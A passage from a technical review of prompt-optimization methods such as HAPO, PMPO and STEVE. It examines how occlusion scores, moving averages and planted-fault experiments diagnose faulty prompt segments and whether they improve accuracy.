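$$s^{(t)} = (1-\lambda)\sum_{j=0}^{t-1}\lambda^{j}\,x_{t-j} + \lambda^{t}s^{(0)}$$

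This is an exponential moving average. Each round has λ times the weight of the next, and the starting value *s*<sup>(0)</sup> has weight λ<sup>*t*</sup>.

If the noise is independent across rounds and has the same variance in each, the variance of the average approaches (1 − λ)/(1 + λ) times that of a single round. Averaging also adds delay, because the scores it combines have a weighted mean age of λ/(1 − λ) rounds.

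| λ | Noise remaining in the long run (standard deviation) | Average age of the scores | Weight on the starting value after seven rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 73% | 0.4 rounds | 0.0002 |
| 0.5 | 58% | 1 round | 0.01 |
| 0.7 | 42% | 2.3 rounds | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 23% | 9 rounds | 0.48 |

Chen and colleagues state neither λ nor the starting values. Their runs lasted 6.71 rounds on average, so a λ of 0.9 would give almost half the weight to the starting value, which doesn't come from any measurement. With a λ of 0.5, the starting value would hardly matter, but more than half the noise would remain.

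Suppose that scores start at 0, λ is 0.9, and masking the refund rule gives −0.6 in every round. The smoothed score is −0.06 after one round and −0.31 after seven. If every segment has been scored for the same number of rounds, all the scores shrink by the same factor and the ranking doesn't change. But HAPO can insert text, and a new segment starts at 0 while older ones may have built up negative scores. If the program takes the highest scores first, as described in the paper's text, the new segment outranks those older ones before there is any evidence about it.

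Sorting from the lowest score up causes the opposite problem. Suppose a faulty rule enters the prompt in the fifth round and scores −0.6 from then on, while an older segment has scored −0.4 since the beginning. After the seventh round, the rule's smoothed score is −0.16 and the older segment's is −0.21, so the rule ranks second even though its raw score is worse.

### Errors that smoothing leaves in place

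Averaging removes only errors that differ from round to round, so it doesn't help with regression to the mean. If a harmless mask scores −0.18 in every round because the program reuses stored failures, its average will approach −0.18. Averaging also doesn't remove the error from a placeholder that always pushes the model towards one label.

HAPO also uses the same sample of questions in every round, so its rounds aren't independent. If the same five errors recur, smoothing over seven rounds is like running the same five messages seven times, which adds little precision, as the table of standard errors shows.

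In practice the error set changes, and smoothed scores are slow to reflect this. Suppose an edit to the refund rule fixes the three errors that the rule had caused. The two remaining errors have nothing to do with refunds, so the rule now scores 0 in every round. If its smoothed score was −0.6 before the edit and λ is 0.9, the score is still −0.35 five rounds later, and the program would still treat the rule as a likely cause of errors.

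The old score may also describe different text, as HAPO's prompts for the date-reasoning task show. In the second round, the instructions were to analyse the date, apply a time adjustment and select the answer. By the fourth round, HAPO had added an instruction to verify the result before selecting an option, which moved selecting from third place to fourth. If the program stores scores by position, it now assigns the old score for selecting to verifying. Storing them by wording means matching the instruction to select with its earlier version, even though HAPO had rewritten it. By the seventh round, HAPO had reworded every instruction in the prompt.

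A segment's effect can change when its neighbours change, even if its own text stays the same. The shop's rule about double labels caused an error only because of the rule about payments, so the double-label rule's earlier score would no longer apply once the payment rule was corrected.

### Combining masking scores with past gains

Before it ranks the segments, HAPO mixes each smoothed score with the results of earlier edits. This is the fifth equation in Chen and colleagues' paper:

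$$\tilde s_k^{(t)} = \alpha_t\, s_k^{(t)} + (1-\alpha_t)\,\frac{1}{|H_k|}\sum_{(\tau,\,\Delta)\in H_k}\Delta\,\gamma^{\,t-\tau}$$

*H<sub>k</sub>* records past improvements from edits to segment *k*. Each entry has a round τ and a gain Δ, presumably in accuracy on the development set. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives older gains less weight, and α<sub>*t*</sub> sets the balance between the two parts. The paper gives no values for γ or α<sub>*t*</sub>.

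Past edits are worth considering because they are direct evidence of what happens when someone changes the text. But a promising segment has a negative masking score and a positive gain from past edits, so the two partly cancel when added. Suppose the refund rule has a masking score of −0.6 and an edit to it two rounds ago raised accuracy by 10 percentage points. With γ at 0.9 and α<sub>*t*</sub> at 0.5, the combined score is −0.30 + 0.04 = −0.26, even though both terms suggest that the rule is worth working on. Using the repair rate, 0.6, in place of the masking score would give 0.34, because both terms would be positive.

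Masking scores and accuracy gains also use different scales. A masking score is a share of the error set, so it can easily reach 0.5 when there are two errors, while gains in accuracy are usually a few hundredths. Unless α<sub>*t*</sub> is small, the masking score will determine most rankings.

The average of past gains is also flawed, because the formula shrinks each old gain but still divides by the full number of entries. If a segment has one gain of 10 points, from the previous round, the history term is 0.090. If it also had a 10-point gain six rounds ago, the term falls to 0.072, so a second success lowers the score. Dividing by the sum of the weights γ<sup>*t*−τ</sup> instead would correct this. The program also needs a rule for segments that nobody has edited, because with no entries, the formula divides by zero.

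It is less clear what a past gain should imply. A successful edit may mean that the model is sensitive to this segment and further changes could help, or that the fault is gone and the program should edit other segments. If *H<sub>k</sub>* contains only improvements, as Chen and colleagues' description suggests, it leaves out the failed edits that would help distinguish these cases. The recorded gains are also likely to be too high, because HAPO picks the edits that did best on a small set of questions.

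### Running averages in other systems

Two other systems from 2026 use the same kind of average under conditions that suit it better. In *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a language model designs reward functions, the formulas that score a robot's performance during training. Each function is a weighted sum of modules, and a program keeps a running credit for every module. The newest value has a weight of 0.7, which corresponds to a λ of 0.3. The credits start at 0 without any correction, but the starting value's weight falls to 30% after the first update and to almost nothing by the end of the nine rounds.

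Every module also has a name, so adding a module doesn't shift the others' scores. But a rewritten module keeps its name, so its score still includes credit from the code it replaced. The low λ limits this effect. Removing the whole weighting scheme cut performance on three tasks to an average of 63.9% of the full system's, but no experiment removed the moving average alone.

*Continual Learning via Self-Probe Gradients* (Cho, Chunara and Cha, 2026) applies a moving average while a language model learns new material. At each training step, the program decides whether the proposed change to each parameter would damage what the model has already learned. These decisions can flip from one step to the next, so the program averages them with a λ of 0.9. Because the average starts at 0, the weights on the decisions add up to well under 1 in the early steps. The program corrects for this exactly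 by dividing the average by the sum of the weights, 1 − λ<sup>*t*</sup>.

Over three runs, the model kept 81.11% of its earlier correct answers without smoothing and 82.32% with it, a difference well within the variation between runs. Smoothing reduced the spread from 2.95 to 0.64 points, which suggests that it mainly made the results more consistent, though three runs are few for judging a spread. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the average lags behind the current step, so it can let through part of a change that the current step would reject. Their method has two advantages over HAPO. Each parameter remains the same parameter throughout training, and there are many more updates, with 678 in one analysis compared with HAPO's six or seven rounds.

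### Keeping a more reliable record

HAPO could adopt the same start-up correction, counting *t* separately for each segment from the round in which it first appeared. In the example of the late faulty rule, dividing each score by the total weight of its real measurements changes −0.16 and −0.21 to −0.6 and −0.4, so the worse segment ranks first again. But after one round, a new segment's corrected score is just its first noisy measurement, so the program should treat it as less certain than an older segment's score.

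When an edit changes a segment's text, the program should restart that segment's average. This requires a permanent label for each segment, as in MLREF, and a rule for how large a change in wording must be to trigger a restart. Restarting discards some history, and if HAPO rewrites most of a prompt in every round, there will be little left to average. The program would then do better to use its runs on more errors in the current round than to keep a moving average.

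For segments that do last, the program could store counts instead of averages. If masking a segment repairs one error in five in the first round and the only remaining error in the second, averaging the two rates gives 60%, but the mask repaired just two errors in six. With *r* for the errors repaired and *n* for the errors tested, the pooled rate is

$$\hat r_k^{(t)} = \frac{\sum_{j}\lambda^{j}\,r_{k,\,t-j}}{\sum_{j}\lambda^{j}\,n_{k,\,t-j}}$$

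A λ below 1 still gives more weight to recent rounds. The rate needs no starting value or start-up correction. A round without errors adds nothing to either sum, so division by zero occurs only if there have been no errors in any round. The shop could keep the same counts for a placebo mask and subtract the placebo's rate.

The program should also record which messages the counts come from. If the shop has tested the same five messages in seven rounds, two messages that are repaired every time will produce 14 repairs in 35 attempts, which is weaker evidence than it may look.

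## Whether the scores find faults and improve prompts

More runs and a placebo mask can make an occlusion score precise, but a precise score may still point to the wrong segment. The optimizer may fail to improve the prompt even when the diagnosis is right, and it may make a good edit when the diagnosis is wrong. Testing whether the scores find real faults therefore requires a separate experiment from testing whether they lead to better prompts.

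### Tests with planted faults

Checking a diagnosis requires knowing the true fault. Nobody knows it for an ordinary prompt, so researchers take a working system, damage one part, and see whether the method identifies that part.

*Prompt Codebooks* (Nath, Kumar and Lall, 2026) did this with an optimizer that assembles a new prompt for every question. A language model picks four instructions from the optimizer's list of 16 short ones, combines them into a prompt, answers the question, and then criticises the answer. Another call divides the criticism into complaints about the choice of instructions, the way the model combined them, and the instructions themselves.

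The test began with questions that the system had answered correctly, taken from HotpotQA, a benchmark that requires facts from several documents. The researchers then damaged one component at a time, which gave them 150 failures with known causes:

| Damage | Failures | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant instruction forced into the selection | 50 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
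| A selected instruction left out of the prompt | 50 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| An instruction replaced by a harmful one | 50 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

Recall is the share of a component's failures that the method traced to it. Precision is the share of the failures blamed on a component that it really caused. F1 combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

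The macro F1, which is the plain average of the three F1 values, is 0.84. The recall figures imply about 125 correct attributions out of 150, where guessing among three components would give 50. That is a good result for a model with 8 billion parameters, but the test only measured whether the method identified the kind of component that had failed. When the planted fault was a harmful instruction, blaming the list of instructions was enough. The method didn't have to identify which of the four selected instructions was harmful, which an occlusion score must do.

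Zhao, Misra and Pandey (2026) set a harder task in *TRACE*. They work at Amazon on AI agents that draw on system prompts, procedure files, a knowledge base and descriptions of software tools. They wrote 60 artificial conversations in which a planted fault in one of these sources leads to a bad answer and the user complains. In one example, a company has lowered the threshold for reviewing invoices from $50,000 to $25,000, but the procedure file still has the old figure. The agent looks up two records showing that a review is needed or pending, ignores both because the file never mentions them, and approves an invoice for $45,000. The fault is harder to trace because several steps look faulty, although the file is the only cause.

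A language model read each conversation backwards from the final answer and named the step where the error began. It was right 72.7% of the time, and the true step was among its top three 85% of the time. No whole number out of 60 gives 72.7%, so it may come from a subset or an average. On ten complex conversations of 14 or 15 steps, accuracy was 40%. A version that judged each step separately got 20%, apparently because it couldn't distinguish a step that introduced the error from one that passed it on.

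The explanation is plausible, but the better method gave four correct answers and the other gave two. Even if those four included the other method's two, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance half the time, according to an exact McNemar test.

In both experiments, a language model read a record of the failure and gave an opinion. Neither experiment masked anything, so the results don't directly measure how well occlusion works. They do provide a baseline for it, since asking a model for an opinion takes less compute than masking every segment. A model reading the record can also identify omissions, which masking can't. In 17 of the 60 *TRACE* conversations, the fault was text missing from the knowledge base or the system prompt.

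ContextCite's search for planted hostile instructions is the closest thing to a test of whether masking can find planted faults. But it measured how much segments influenced a given response, and a segment can have a lot of influence without being wrong.

### A planted-fault test for occlusion

Neither Chen and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues, who developed PMPO, tested their masking scores on planted faults. Such a test would take little work, but the obvious design is too easy to pass. Suppose the shop adds a false rule about gift cards to a working prompt, collects the messages that the model now mislabels, and masks each segment in turn. Deleting the false rule restores the original prompt, which labelled those messages correctly. The rule will therefore score close to −1 by construction, and the test will mostly measure noise.

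It is better to damage a segment that was already there, because masking it then leaves a prompt that nobody has tested. The shop could start from a refund rule that covers only customers who ask for a refund, and widen it to everyone who mentions one. A fair test would mix several kinds of damage:

| Planted fault | What masking one segment should show |
|---|---|
| A correct rule made too broad | A low score, if the model copes without the rule |
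| A correct rule made vague | A score near 0, if the model also errs without the rule |
| A false rule added in two places | A score near 0 for both copies |
| A rule deleted | No segment to blame |
| No fault, but sums too hard for the model | No segment to blame, though some may score low |

A method that always picks a segment will be wrong on the last two rows, so a test without them would make occlusion look better than it is.

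For each damaged prompt, the shop would first run the undamaged version several times and keep only the messages that the model reliably gets right. It would then introduce the fault, keep the messages that now reliably fail, and score every segment and a placebo mask. It would report how often the damaged segment has the lowest score, separately for each kind of damage. With ten segments, random guessing would find the damaged one 10% of the time. A language model asked to pick the damaged segment from the same failures would be a stronger baseline.

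About 50 prompts of each kind would be enough for a rough answer. If the true success rate were 80%, the standard error would be just under 6 percentage points, compared with almost 13 for ten prompts.

### How well HAPO's prompts perform

There is more evidence on whether prompts improve. Chen and colleagues tested HAPO with three models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL-Plus) on four benchmarks: BBH, GSM8K and two sets of questions about images. HAPO's prompts had the best score in 11 of the 12 combinations. The exception was Gemini on BBH, where HAPO scored 89.76 and TextGrad 90.19.

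HAPO's average lead was 13.28 points over the plain instruction to think step by step, but only about 1.5 points over the best competitor in each combination. The main results include no measure of spread, so it is hard to know how many of the 11 wins would recur in a second run. TextGrad was tested only on the text benchmarks, so HAPO had fewer competitors on the image ones.

APE, a simpler method that generates and ranks whole prompts, needed an average of 453 model calls per task, compared with HAPO's 2,080. TextGrad needed about 2,365 on ordinary tasks and 31,419 on GSM8K, and OPRO, which scored its candidates on the entire training set, averaged 49,055. HAPO made fewer calls than TextGrad and OPRO in large part because it used 3% samples, and any of these methods would need fewer calls on so few examples.

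The starting scores are also surprisingly low. GPT-4o scored 69.73 on GSM8K when told to think step by step, while Zhao and colleagues report 90.7% for Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, under a similar instruction. GPT-4o's score is probably lower because HAPO's grader scores steps as well as results. If so, part of the improvement may come from better laid-out solutions rather than more correct answers.

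One of HAPO's published examples also suggests this. The task was to count letters or words in an image. In the third round, the prompt was a single sentence asking for the exact number as a numeral, and it scored 28.83. By the seventh round, the prompt scored 67.89. It had gained a worked example with the answer written as "2", "two" and "twice", several warnings against extra text, and a request for "alignment with the scoring rules", but no explanation of how to count.

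### Whether HAPO's selection step matters

To learn what the occlusion scores contribute, one would run HAPO with and without them and change nothing else. Chen and colleagues don't report that experiment. They removed two components of the meta-prompt and separately compared their "analytical" selection with a random one. All of this used GPT-4o on two tasks, judging whether invented sentences about sports are plausible and answering questions about images:

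| Version of HAPO | Sports sentences | Image questions |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 76.8 | 65.7 |
| Without "Prioritizing Weak Elements" | 71.9 | 60.2 |
| Without "Structured Reasoning" | 73.5 | 62.1 |
| Without either | 68.4 | 56.8 |
| Random selection | 70.2 | 58.3 |

Random selection also took eight rounds to settle instead of four, and its results varied more (±5.2 points against ±1.8). This comparison is the paper's best evidence that choosing where to edit is worth the effort. But the paper doesn't specify whether the random version selected segments, edits or whole prompts at random, and it describes the analytical version only as the one that uses the full meta-prompt. The difference in results could come from the occlusion scores, the record of past gains, the rule that allocates trials or the meta-prompt.

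The result for the version without either component adds to the doubt. If that version still used the occlusion scores, then HAPO with the scores and a poorer meta-prompt did slightly worse than HAPO with random selection.

The full system's image score, 65.7, also appears in another experiment on the same task, where it is the score for images with a red box drawn around the answer as a hint. The original images scored 61.5. Chen and colleagues may have used the marked images throughout, which would make the comparison fair. If only the full system had them, its lead over random selection would shrink from 7.4 points to 3.2 on the original images.

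### PMPO with and without masking

Zhao and colleagues tested PMPO without its masking step, an experiment that is missing for HAPO. On BBH with Qwen2.5-14B, the complete system reached 80.63%. Accuracy fell to 79.05% when they removed only the masking step, to 77.96% when they also removed the focus on high-loss examples, and to 76.74% when they removed the preference loss as well.

The version with masking scored 1.58 points higher, a difference of about 100 questions if the test covered all 6,511. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of questions, but it might be due to chance in the optimization. An optimizer that samples its rewrites will produce a different prompt each time, and the paper gives only one score per version, with no measure of spread.

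The result also doesn't establish that the masking scores themselves helped. PMPO shows its masking analysis to the model that rewrites the prompt, but that model can ignore it. The model may have used the scores to find weak segments, or it may have written better prompts simply because it saw the old one divided into parts. Giving it the same scores shuffled among the segments would distinguish between these explanations. PMPO also measures cross-entropy over a whole batch, while HAPO scores answers as right or wrong and uses only failures, so even a clear success for PMPO would not show that HAPO's scores work.

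PMPO's overall results are mixed. It had the best average on BBH (80.6%, against 78.0% for EvoPrompt, the runner-up) and the best or joint best score on 11 of 23 tasks. Its lead in mathematics was very small. It got 94.0% on GSM8K, where two other optimizers got 93.9%. On AQUA-RAT it got 84.6%, and the unoptimized instruction "Let's think step by step" got 84.3%. If that test had 254 questions, as one of the paper's tables states, the difference is one question.

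The AQUA-RAT run also shows that an optimizer can improve a prompt substantially before there are separate parts to mask. The run started from that same five-word instruction, which has no independent parts, and the first rewrite produced more than a quarter of the total decline in loss.

Some of what PMPO finds isn't specific to one model. On BBH's navigation task, Llama 3.1 8B scored 80.0% with a prompt optimized for it and 86.0% with one optimized for a larger Qwen model. If PMPO helped mainly by repairing segments that mislead a particular model, the prompt optimized for Llama would probably have scored higher.

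### Improvement from wrong answers

Melcer and colleagues raise a more serious challenge by testing whether an optimizer needs to be right about the errors at all. They used textual-gradient methods, in which a language model criticises the outputs and rewrites the prompt accordingly. The model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the tasks were graduate-level science questions, puzzles about who is lying, and arithmetic with invented operators. In some runs they replaced the reference answers in the training examples with wrong ones.

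If the improvement depended on diagnosing real mistakes, this should have eliminated it, but accuracy did not drop significantly on any of the three tasks. With 30 runs per version, each comparison had a 79% chance of detecting a large effect (0.8 standard deviations), so a smaller loss could have gone unnoticed. With five runs, the chance was only 12%, so the lack of a significant drop is very weak evidence that accuracy held up.

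Their explanation is that optimizers mostly learn the general form of a task, such as reasoning before answering, keeping within the length limit, or not giving up and answering "unknown". Little of the advice depends on any particular question. Two other results fit this explanation. Training for 100 steps on the same 30 questions raised accuracy on them no higher than the first ten steps had, so the prompts weren't picking up details of those questions. Asking a model to improve the prompt without giving it any examples also raised accuracy in science and arithmetic.

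The examples did help on the puzzles and the arithmetic, however, where feedback from them produced better results than the version without examples. Removing the reference answers, instead of falsifying them, also worsened results on the puzzles when each new prompt automatically replaced the old one.

Any improvement that remains when an optimizer is given false reference answers can't come from attributing errors correctly, because the optimizer has no correct record of which outputs were errors. A rise in accuracy is therefore no evidence that its diagnosis was right. But the experiment doesn't show that attribution is useless, because it didn't test whether choosing the right segment to rewrite would have added to the gain. The feedback was a model's opinion, not a masking score, and the methods rewrote the whole prompt.

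Running HAPO with falsified answers would test whether its scores help improve prompts. The answers in the development set would have to stay correct, since HAPO uses those to judge its edits. A mask would count as a repair whenever it pushed the model to the false answer, so the scores would single out segments more or less arbitrarily. If the final prompts were just as good, the scores could hardly be responsible for their quality.

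Melcer and colleagues also looked at why testing candidates on separate questions sometimes helps. On the puzzles, choosing the best of five new prompts at each step beat accepting every new prompt (*p* = 0.0014). Testing a single candidate and either accepting or rejecting it gave no significant benefit (*p* = 0.44). Most of the gain seems to come from having several chances to find a good prompt. HAPO has 20 candidate edits per round, so it might do fairly well even with badly chosen segments. A comparison with randomly chosen segments is only fair if they get the same number of tries.

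### Learning from failures only

HAPO computes its scores on failures alone. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *STEVE*, offer some support for learning from failures, along with a warning. Their optimizer builds on TextGrad, generates criticism only from wrong answers, and checks each revision against questions that the original prompt answered correctly. The table gives accuracy for GPT-3.5 Turbo, with GPT-4o writing the prompts:

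| Training signal | GSM8K | StrategyQA | Object counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial prompt) | 76.3 | 88.7 | 77.9 |
| Correct answers only | 76.5 | 86.8 | 76.1 |
| All answers | 82.5 | 90.1 | 87.1 |
| Failures only, no check on solved questions | 84.1 | 91.5 | 92.2 |
| Failures only, with the check | 86.2 | 93.2 | 95.7 |

Criticizing correct answers was useless or harmful, presumably because the model had to invent something to change. Criticizing only failures worked better than criticizing all answers, but the two rows may differ in more than the choice of examples. The figures for all answers are identical to those the *STEVE* paper gives elsewhere for ordinary TextGrad, whereas STEVE, for example, writes three candidates per step and keeps the best.

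An optimizer can make a prompt worse if it keeps going. In one run on failures without the check, accuracy rose from 74.1% to 88.9%, then fell to 73.2% after 12 steps, when the prompt had grown past 1,000 tokens. The rules added for each hard case had interfered with easy cases.

STEVE's check accepts a revision if

$$I > \lambda_t R, \qquad \lambda_t = 1.5 + 0.1t$$

where *I* is the improvement on a batch of four failures, *R* is the drop on 20 questions solved earlier, and *t* is the step, counted from 0. A revision that repairs two of the four failures and breaks six of the 20 solved questions has *I* = 0.5 and *R* = 0.3. It passes at step 0, where the threshold is 0.45, and fails at step 2, where it is 0.51.

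This allows revisions that lower overall accuracy. If the model answers 75% of questions correctly with the current prompt, that revision would correct half of the remaining 25% but make 30% of the 75% wrong, for a net loss of 10 percentage points. To rule out a net loss at that accuracy, λ would have to be 3, but it reaches only 2.6 by the last of the 12 steps. STEVE compensates by choosing its final prompt using separate validation questions.

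The results for correct answers seem to conflict with those of Melcer and colleagues, whose optimizers did well with false references, but the two may be compatible. A false reference makes a correct answer look like a failure, and the resulting criticism may still include sound general advice, whereas a correct answer compared with a true reference leaves nothing to criticise. This explanation is only a guess, because the two teams also used very different models.

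STEVE's findings suggest that occlusion should take its evidence from failures but that every edit should be tested on successes too, as HAPO does with its development set. They don't show whether masking finds the right segment, because STEVE never scores segments.

The same paper tested newer models, with GPT-5.4 mini answering and GPT-5.4 writing the prompts. STEVE raised accuracy from 18% to 52% on a harder object-counting task and from 24% to 44% on geometric shapes, while TextGrad reached 44% and 34%. These scores are all even numbers, which suggests about 50 test questions per task, so STEVE's 8-point lead over TextGrad in counting would be four questions. On a cleaned-up version of GSM8K, the initial prompt already scored 98.0% and STEVE's prompt scored 98.3%, about three more problems out of 1,009. Optimization still helped these models on tasks where they did badly, but a model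 that rarely fails gives an error-based method few errors to use and little room to improve accuracy.

### Diagnosis and repair in one experiment

*TRACE* shows that a system can often recommend the right repair after a wrong diagnosis. After naming a suspect step, the system reads the actual files and recommends a change. Its recommendations were correct 82% of the time overall and 67% of the time when it had named the wrong step. If these figures and the 72.7% for diagnosis come from the same conversations, a correct diagnosis raised the chance of a correct recommendation only from 67% to about 88%. A recommendation counted as correct if it matched the planted fault's file and the kind of change it needed. Zhao, Misra and Pandey did not rerun the agent to see whether the change worked.

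A single experiment could test whether HAPO's scores find faults and whether they improve prompts. The experimenters would start from prompts with planted faults and run two versions of the optimizer, one with the real occlusion scores and one with the same scores shuffled among the segments. Everything else would be identical, including the meta-prompt, the number of candidate edits and the development set. For each run, they would record whether the optimizer selected the faulty segment, whether the final prompt still contained the fault, and how accurate that prompt was on new questions.

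The number of runs needed depends on how much the results vary. If the spreads that Chen and colleagues report are standard deviations, detecting a 2-point difference in accuracy with 80% probability would take about 13 runs of each version at a spread of 1.8 points, and about 106 at a spread of 5.2. At 2,080 calls per run, the comparison would take between about 54,000 and 441,000 calls. The lower figure is close to the number of calls OPRO used on an average task.
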